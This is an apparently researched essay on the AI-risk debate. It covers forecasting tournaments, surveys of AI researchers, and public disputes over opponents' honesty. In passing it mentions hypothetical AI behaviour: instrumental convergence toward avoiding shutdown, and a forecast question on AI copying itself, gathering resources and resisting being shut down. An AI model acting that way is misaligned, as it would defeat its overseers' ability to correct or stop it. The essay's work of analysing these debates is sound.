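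The two camps also agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both thought it very likely, at 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being, the median pessimist gave a 40% chance and the median optimist 30%. But the pessimists put most of that risk before 2100, while the optimists spread it over the centuries after. The pessimists' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The optimists' was 2450, and three of the 11 optimists said it would never happen.

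Many of the optimists said they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, including extinction, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Their concern makes it hard to dismiss them as promoters of the industry.

### What they thought of each other

After participants had put in up to 100 hours of work, the researchers also asked what they thought of the other group. Seven of the 11 optimists were satisfied or very satisfied with the pessimists, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 pessimists were satisfied or very satisfied with the optimists, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. With so few people, the difference between one and three dissatisfied participants means little.

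Being satisfied with opponents is different from thinking them honest, though. A participant could be satisfied with opponents who were punctual and polite while believing they were deceiving themselves, or dissatisfied with honest opponents who never answered his questions. Nobody asked participants directly about the other group's sincerity, truth-seeking or competence. In additional comments, some expressed doubts about the other group's competence, saying it had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

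The moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges on the forum became combative. One optimist, who appears under the alias Blake, wrote that the pessimists spend "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity", working through doom scenarios that will probably have little to do with reality. Blake cast doubt on the pessimists' truth-seeking by blaming their beliefs on the company they keep, which is a mild version of the charge of cult thinking.

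Blake, an optimist, also wrote of the optimists' "smug dismissiveness", but he was answering a question about the best arguments on the other side, and wrote as a pessimist might. In the full sentence, he complains that the optimists have given no convincing reply to the argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. The phrase is not evidence that any pessimist found the optimists smug. At most, it shows that one optimist thought pessimists did, or joked that they did. If he meant it, he at least doubted that the optimists showed their opponents much respect.

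### Whose change of mind would count

The crux forecasts are better evidence than the survey because they show how much weight each side would give to the other's opinions. For each possible event before 2030, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then ranked the events by how much learning whether they happened could be expected to change a person's estimate of catastrophe.

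Each camp's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The optimists' question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median optimist would raise their own estimate to 1%. The pessimists' question was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates. If so, the median pessimist would drop to 6%. Neither answer would be very informative. It would be worth about 1% as much to the median optimist, and 2% as much to the median pessimist, as hearing from an infallible oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

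The pessimists would also give some weight to the superforecasters' views, though they found that question only about a sixth as informative as the one about alignment researchers. But seven of the nine optimists who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference to them if those researchers changed their minds, and the other two said they would be somewhat less worried.

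Different priors can't easily explain that. Suppose an alignment researcher learns something that lowers her probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Her odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 9, a factor of 2.25. An optimist who started from a much lower prior, but trusted her to judge evidence well, should divide his own odds by the same factor and go from 0.1% to about 0.04%, but the median optimist stayed at 0.1%.

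People making a ten-minute forecast may not bother with hundredths of a percent, though the median optimist did go down to 0.05% on another quick question, about what would follow if corporate investment in AI collapsed. A better defense is that the researcher might have come round to arguments the optimist already accepts, which would teach him nothing new. An optimist called Gus said something like this, pointing out that these researchers seem to think very differently from him and that his response would depend on why they had changed their minds. Even so, there must be some chance that new evidence would change their minds, and an optimist who trusted them would allow for it.

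Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two groups "largely do not trust one another's analyses". The optimists seem to have doubted that alignment researchers' opinions follow the evidence closely enough to be useful, though nothing in the forecasts suggests they thought the researchers were lying. This doubt amounts to the near-total distrust an optimist needs to hold a forecast of 0.12% if the pessimists trust him and the two sides share a prior.

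Rosenberg and colleagues think participants who listened mainly to their own side were more likely treating their peers as a source of information than conforming. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising has probably come to light. A truth-seeker would respond to that, and someone who only wanted to belong would follow the group whatever its reasons, so both would give the same forecasts. Both camps showed this pattern. The superforecasters' top crux was whether other superforecasters would change their minds, so an optimist who cites the finding as proof that pessimists think as a group has to explain why the superforecasters did the same.

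### A cooperative sample

The survey results probably make relations between the two camps look better than they are. The researchers looked for people who would be collaborative, paid them, and had a moderator on most calls. The pessimists also knew that Open Philanthropy was funding the project and that its staff had recommended some of them, which may have encouraged them to be polite. Someone who thinks the other side is a cult or a front for industry probably would not have signed up for eight weeks of conversation with it, and the researchers probably would not have chosen such a person.

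The selection may also have made agreement harder to reach. The researchers drew the optimists from people who still put the chance of extinction below 1% after the tournament, which partly selected for people whom four months of argument had not persuaded.

But the lack of agreement is more informative because the participants were cooperative. They had time, good information and mostly civil opponents, and they could state each other's case, yet the gap between them hardly narrowed. If the main obstacle had been a suspicion that the other side was insincere, eight weeks of close contact should have done more to remove it. The remaining disagreement seems to come from different starting assumptions and low confidence in how the other side reasons.

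Rosenberg and colleagues describe differences of both kinds. The optimists tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The pessimists started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led less intelligent ones to go extinct, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. The pessimists were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the optimists considered a poor way to predict the future.

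Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about what to make of that last difference. One asked whether the pessimists trust long arguments on every subject or only on this one, since trusting them only here would be special pleading. Another replied that the pessimists have no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. That seems to explain why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

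*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* gives a rough standard for judging how unusual it was that so little changed. In its survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, although many came away with a more nuanced view. Continued disagreement after working together is therefore no special sign of bad faith in the AI debate, since academics in other disputes behave much the same way.

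### An hour at Harvard

People who have not yet taken a side are easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, one of the five alignment researchers named in the pessimists' top crux, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and end of the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

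Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming AI companies go ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The largest changes were among people who knew least about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
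|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, too few to support a conclusion. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was also helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

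Still, if people respond to arguments, we would expect those less familiar with the arguments to move more, as they did here. Someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to raise her estimate when she hears it again. The newcomers were hearing much of the case for the first time, and an hour of it moved more than half of them. The optimists in the Institute's project had already been through the tournament and then spent weeks reading and discussing the pessimists' case, so few of the arguments can still have been new to them. The main remaining reason for them to move was that their opponents still believed those arguments, and they gave that very little weight.

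The Harvard audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers. The audience had heard one advocate, with a moderator to raise objections. If a superforecaster had given the talk, they might well have left with lower estimates and just as much confidence.

### Whose forecasts have done better

Another reader of the Institute's summary thought the optimists were right not to change their minds. He wrote that if an argument fails to persuade a group of smart people with good track records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He added that the pessimists have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%.

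The point about bias has some merit, but superforecasters have something at stake too. Their reputation comes from a style of forecasting that relies heavily on how often things have happened in the past, and that style is likely to miss a sudden catastrophe caused by a new technology. The point about track records is easier to check because some of the tournament's questions now have answers.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

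| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the forecasters'. The results count in the experts' favor, but multiplying the four ratios together would be wrong because all four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models.

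Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how likely they thought the various catastrophes were. So neither camp can yet cite its record as a reason for the other to defer to it.

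The optimists in the 2023 project didn't commit to changing their minds if AI improved quickly, either. On most of the questions about AI capabilities, such as whether AI would write popular apps and academic review articles on its own, the median optimist said the answer would make little or no difference. That was consistent if they expected powerful AI this century anyway and thought extinction unlikely for other reasons. But it means faster progress on benchmarks won't close the gap between the two groups by itself.

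Superforecasters have raised their estimates of how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a different and larger panel of experts and superforecasters, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers to the same question nine months apart. Panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the difference between them. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it slightly earlier than the median expert, in 2047 rather than 2050.

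The two groups also hold similar views on disasters well short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gives a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gives 62%. The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 is 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The Institute's summary has no matching figure for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether their estimate of the worst outcomes has risen along with their estimate of AI's importance. The experts include economists and industry leaders and, unlike those in the 2023 project, are not pessimists as a group.

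Most of the 2023 cruxes have until 2030 to resolve. The one that should bring the camps closest together is whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pessimist gave this a 25% chance and the median optimist 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with Blake, who puts the risk at 0.2%, and a pessimist called Yael, who puts it at 22.9%. On average, the answer should narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Nearly all of the narrowing would come from Yael worrying less if nobody finds these abilities. If someone does find them, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, leaving them further apart than in 2023.

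## What surveys of AI researchers show, and why each camp distrusts the other's surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had 22 participants, all of whom had agreed to work with the other side. Surveys reach thousands of researchers who haven't agreed to that. The best-known surveys of AI researchers cover respondents' views on AI but don't seem to include a question about whether experts in the opposing camp are honest, unbiased or competent, so readers have to infer what respondents think of each other.

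A survey that settled whether the two camps regard each other as honest truth-seekers would first ask for each respondent's own probability of catastrophe, to sort people into camps. Respondents would then estimate what share of a specific group, such as researchers who put the risk above 10%, privately believe the figures they give, what share would change their minds if the evidence changed, even if they lost income or friends, and what share know the subject well enough to judge it. They would answer the same questions about their own camp, because someone who thinks a third of all researchers exaggerate isn't accusing opponents in particular. They would also guess how the other camp would answer about them, to test whether any regard is mutual.

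The survey could also test whether distrust explains the disagreement by asking how likely it is that a typical opponent's estimate follows the evidence. If the optimists' distrust alone explains the gap between 20% and 0.12%, an optimist should answer 0.6% at most. If he answered 50%, a different prior would be the likelier explanation.

The closest survey dates from autumn 2019 and measures trust in organizations rather than in either camp. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each rated how much they would trust five organizations, picked at random from a longer list, to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and international research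 bodies such as CERN averaged above 2. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other companies, and Facebook scored lowest among the American ones. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73.

Those ratings date from an earlier stage of the industry, when OpenAI had set up its profit-making arm only months before and Anthropic did not exist. They also measure trust in organizations, which is different from trust in a colleague's word. A respondent could think badly of Facebook and still take the opinions of LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, about AI at face value.

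### Who knows the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a smaller survey that addresses the disagreement more directly. P(doom) is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

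Of those who replied, 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The 43% are therefore not all optimists. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and keeps hearing estimates of 50% could reasonably agree with both. Agreeing that the risks are overstated also doesn't show whether a respondent thinks the people overstating them are honestly mistaken or making a sales pitch.

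The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group also knew less about AI safety research. Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms from that research, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

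A pessimist can take this as evidence that optimists aren't competent on this question, because they dismiss a case they haven't studied. Field leans toward this view, suggesting that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. The survey paper quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, as saying that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

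An optimist can reply that most people who know the vocabulary of AI safety learned it after finding the arguments convincing, since convinced people read more and some take jobs in the field. A survey about astrology would probably also find that people who know its terms believe in it more than others do. The problem is worse in Field's sample because most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship program that supported the survey. The optimist can also accuse the pessimists of incompetence in return, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

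The data are too limited to decide between these readings. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The average scores Field reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only seven safety researchers were surveyed.

A much larger survey casts doubt on the link between ignorance and optimism. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its *FAQ* on the method reports that in 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was the same among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If unfamiliarity strongly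 reduced concern, this group's median should have been lower, though medians can hide differences when people answer in round numbers.

A better test is to teach people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field tried this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, and the reading took under five minutes, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The longer trials described earlier are more informative. Many newcomers shifted their views in the hour-long trial at Harvard, while the optimists in the Institute's project barely shifted theirs after eight weeks with the pessimists' case. Unfamiliarity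 with the arguments may therefore explain some of the low estimates among ordinary researchers, but not those of optimists who know the arguments well.

Field also asked what respondents found implausible or problematic in their text. One thought that a forecast based on growing computing power reflected "the same bullshit thinking" as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. Another wrote that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows better than to extrapolate from a graph. The question invited complaints and Field selected which ones to print, so we can't tell from them how common such contempt is. The respondents Field quotes attack the reasoning, and none of them accuses an author of lying.

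### Three percent and more than half

Two surveys from 2024 seem to contradict each other about how many AI researchers take extinction risk seriously. In June and July, a team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take the first survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses, equal to 4.3% of those invited. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

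One survey team asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned hype (5.1%). Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The second is the AI Impacts survey that Alexander cites. More than half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

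The increase in the median from 5% to at least 10% in a year may reflect the wording of the question rather than growing concern. AI Impacts asks about extinction in several slightly different ways, and in 2023 one version already had a median of 10%. The 5% comes from other versions, including one that 1,321 people answered and for which Kestin and Soares give a mean of 16.2%. Alexander doesn't say which version his figure comes from.

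The London team and AI Impacts asked different questions, so their results are compatible. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and be nearly certain that AI will make misinformation worse. When AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she says 10%, which puts her in the majority who say 10% or more. When the London team asks for her greatest worry, she may well say misinformation, because it is already happening or because she can do something about it. If 55 of every 100 researchers gave extinction 10% or more, and only three of them worried about it most, both surveys would come out as they did.

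The London team also split the pessimists' concerns across categories, counting existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and human "disempowerment" (1.0%). An answer could belong to up to three categories, so these four overlap to some unknown extent, but together they cover at most 10.4% of answers. At that maximum, they would nearly equal malicious use, the largest single category. Some answers about malicious use may also concern extinction, since a terrorist could use AI to design a plague, and the AI Impacts question covers that too. But merging categories also helps the other side, since almost 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

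Optimists can still cite the 3% as some evidence that many researchers don't firmly believe their own estimates. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. If over half the field firmly believed that figure, more people would surely put extinction first. Many researchers may say 10% when they mean only that they can't rule it out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that most respondents to the 2023 survey were performing a careful risk analysis, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts itself discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. To the extent that they do, the surveys overstate the number of pessimists.

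The answers about hype are slight evidence of what researchers think of each other. Just over half of the London respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who agreed, while existential risk and alignment was the main worry of 1% and 5% respectively. The complaints about hype need not be about pessimists, however, because the category covers any overpromising. Researchers in companies raised it more often than those in universities (7% to 4%), and many of them may have had their own companies' marketing in mind.

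Answers to policy questions are weaker evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could favor that whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, or for unrelated reasons, such as concern about jobs.

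### The dispute over the surveys

Both survey teams have published criticisms of the other's methods, and those criticisms show how each camp treats evidence that suits its opponents.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 4.3% |
| Payment | About $50 each | None |
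| What they asked | The probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The one greatest worry |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 3.4% named existential risk |

Critics of AI Impacts object to its questions and its funding. Dietterich was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her invitation, and guessed that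 junior people and those eager to be heard were more likely to reply.

Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds helped fund the AI Impacts survey. Both have also supported campaigns about existential risk, and some researchers suspect that the funders' concern with it shaped the survey's questions. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts itself focuses on existential risk. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

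A comment below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raises another problem, which is that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 5%, that share would fall to 7.5% of all those invited.

Grace has good evidence against anything so extreme. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't have dominated the sample. She knows of a few people who, like Dietterich, didn't take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents,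 though she thinks that unlikely. The share giving an answer of 5% or more would fall from 50% to about 46% if that figure were right, all of these people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

Her evidence does less to answer the complaint about framing. People who have barely thought about a subject are probably the most likely to take their cue from the wording of a question. They gave the same 5% as everyone else, which clears AI Impacts of having recruited too many enthusiasts, but the question itself may still have suggested that a few percent was a sensible answer. AI Impacts varies the wording to check for such effects, and the answers hardly change. However, every version asks how likely extinction is. The London question avoids this by mentioning no dangers, but it doesn't record the dangers that came second.

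Grace says that funding for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to the respondents. She sees little incentive to please funders, let alone to do "extremely dishonorable things" for them. This defends her sincerity, which most of the critics had not questioned. People who belong to a movement that worries about extinction may honestly think that extinction is the natural thing to ask about. Her remarks to Scientific American address this better. She said that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than outsiders think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, which suggests that she has at least examined her own position.

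In October 2025 she also criticized the London survey, writing that its response rate was 4% and that the team reported no effort to measure or reduce the bias this might cause, didn't choose its population transparently, and apparently discarded 20% of completed surveys. The 20% figure is right, since the team received 5,318 completed surveys and analyzed 4,260. But O'Donovan and colleagues answered two of these complaints in the paper they published the following March. They used only surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, and they described how they built the list of authors from which they randomly chose people to invite. The low response rate is harder to excuse, particularly because the team accuses other surveys of poor design.

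The London researchers also have an outlook of their own. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the language of existential risk grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". Karanam also did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped those categories. A pessimist could therefore say about the London survey what critics say about AI Impacts, that the researchers had a view about which worries were respectable before they counted any. In both cases the accusation is of bias, which is a doubt about truth-seeking, but neither team accuses the other of inventing data.

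The two survey teams also read each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to Grace's FAQ as an "interesting response", and AI Impacts offers a reanalysis of its 2023 survey with open-source code, so a skeptic can check the calculations without trusting Grace. A joint survey, in which each team wrote half the questions and the same researchers answered all of them, would show how many of those who give extinction a 10% chance also worry about it most. It could also ask about honesty and competence, which the existing surveys don't.

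## What leading figures have said about each other's honesty, 2023 to 2026

No survey has asked AI experts whether their opponents are honest, so the most direct evidence is what some of them have said about each other in public. These statements can show that a certain kind of distrust or respect exists, but not how common it is. The speakers are also unusually prominent, and several run companies or have books to sell.

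### The three Turing laureates

In late October 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said they were doing this because they would rather not compete with open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Hinton answered on X that Ng was alleging a conspiracy and that his own case didn't fit it, because "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". Ng replied that he hadn't called it a conspiracy, but that exaggerated fears were doing harm, for example by putting students off working in AI.

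Ng had directed his accusation at companies that lobby, and Hinton no longer worked for one. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't show much about whether the companies do. Ng had not treated Hinton as a lobbyist either. The two had discussed catastrophic risk that June, and Ng said afterwards that both wanted AI scientists to work towards a consensus on it, as climate scientists had on warming.

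LeCun took Ng's side but distinguished more sharply between the people giving the warnings. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research. He also told Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying". He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition.

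LeCun judges academic colleagues differently from company heads. He credited Hinton and Bengio with sincerity when he said they were helping inadvertently, though he thought they were wrong about the danger and careless about who would profit from their warnings. The company heads, in his account, knew what they were doing. LeCun had an interest of his own, because he worked for Meta, which released its models openly and would have suffered under the rules he opposed.

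LeCun's verdict on Amodei has changed. In June 2025 he wrote that a man who fears AI and keeps building it must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a huge superiority complex. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude for a largely automated espionage campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation. LeCun told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." By October 2026 he had concluded that Amodei was deluded.

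In that October interview, LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", explaining that he meant effective altruists. He blamed their "paranoia" for bad decisions inside AI companies. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, but LeCun said he was "totally into it" and was only trying to keep his distance from the movement's main funder. LeCun thus accused Amodei of misrepresenting his loyalties, while accepting that he believes what he says about AI.

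Hinton has been politer about LeCun. In 2023 he wrote that since LeCun thinks the risk of an AI takeover is tiny, LeCun must be giving almost no weight to "the opinions of many other equally qualified experts". Hinton credited LeCun with competence and didn't mention Meta. His reasoning is close to Aumann's, and it amounts to accusing LeCun of a self-favoring prior.

Whether Hinton's inference is right depends on how people combine opinions. Suppose an optimist would put the risk at 0.01% on his own reasoning, a pessimist puts it at 50%, and the optimist gives the pessimist's view a quarter of the weight. He gets 12.5% if he averages the two probabilities, but 0.1%, which most people would still call tiny, if he averages the logarithms of the odds. LeCun's very low estimate therefore doesn't prove that he ignores his peers, though if he does listen to them, his estimate before considering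 their views must have been even lower.

Hinton seems to follow his own advice. In 2024 he said that he personally put the risk above 50%, but that he gives a lower figure because other experts think the danger is smaller. Moving from 50% to 15% out of respect for someone at 0.1% means giving that person about a quarter of the weight on the log-odds scale. This is stronger evidence of regard than a compliment, because Hinton lowered the estimate he gives. Since his public figure already takes the optimists' views into account, averaging it with LeCun's counts them twice.

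Bengio has written about why colleagues resist arguments about AI risk. In August 2023 he published an essay on the psychology of researchers who confront these risks, using himself as an example. He had known the arguments for years without taking them seriously, which he attributed partly to the wish to feel good about one's own work. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, he argued against objections such as that human-level AI is centuries away, that a smarter AI would also be kinder, and that slowing down would hand the lead to China. He also thought the enormous sums at stake helped explain why the debate was so heated.

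Bengio's explanation casts doubt on his colleagues' truth-seeking, but he admits that he failed in the same way. The same psychology could distort a pessimist's judgment too, since someone who wants to be important could exaggerate a danger.

### Critics of the field's ideas

Other experts object to the whole intellectual movement behind AI safety. In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Rationalism and effective altruism. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and much of the effort to make AGI safe.

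This charge concerns truth-seeking rather than sincerity, since Gebru and Torres are saying that the belief in AGI's supreme importance came from a tradition rather than from evidence. Even if their history is right, it doesn't show that the belief is false or that its holders never tested it. Gebru and Torres also don't fit neatly into either camp, because they think AI companies are doing serious harm now and they criticize people who promise an AI utopia as severely as people who fear extinction.

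The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that enthusiasts and pessimists make the same mistake, crediting the technology with powers it lacks. Ball reports that in the autumn of 2026 Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Her complaint is about competence, since knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on how a civilization might end. This counts against LeCun's confidence as much as Hinton's. By the same standard a linguist isn't an expert either, and it is hard to say who would be.

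The harshest pessimists mostly criticize the AI companies, including the one run by a fellow pessimist. Yudkowsky and Soares titled a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They think AI developers, like alchemists, can sometimes produce striking results without understanding why. They doubt the developers' competence at the task they consider most important, controlling an AI smarter than its makers.

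Distrust doesn't always follow the line between optimists and pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, yet they agree with many of its staff that AI might kill everyone. A pessimist can also think an Anthropic researcher's plans are reckless and still treat her fear of AI as evidence.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that their safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor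 to go faster if they stopped.

Coxon accused his former employers of recklessness but also vouched for his colleagues' sincerity, writing that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, an admission unlikely to help sell its products. Stanciuc saw no hypocrisy in the exchange. Both men thought the danger was real, but they disagreed about whether someone who believes that should stay.

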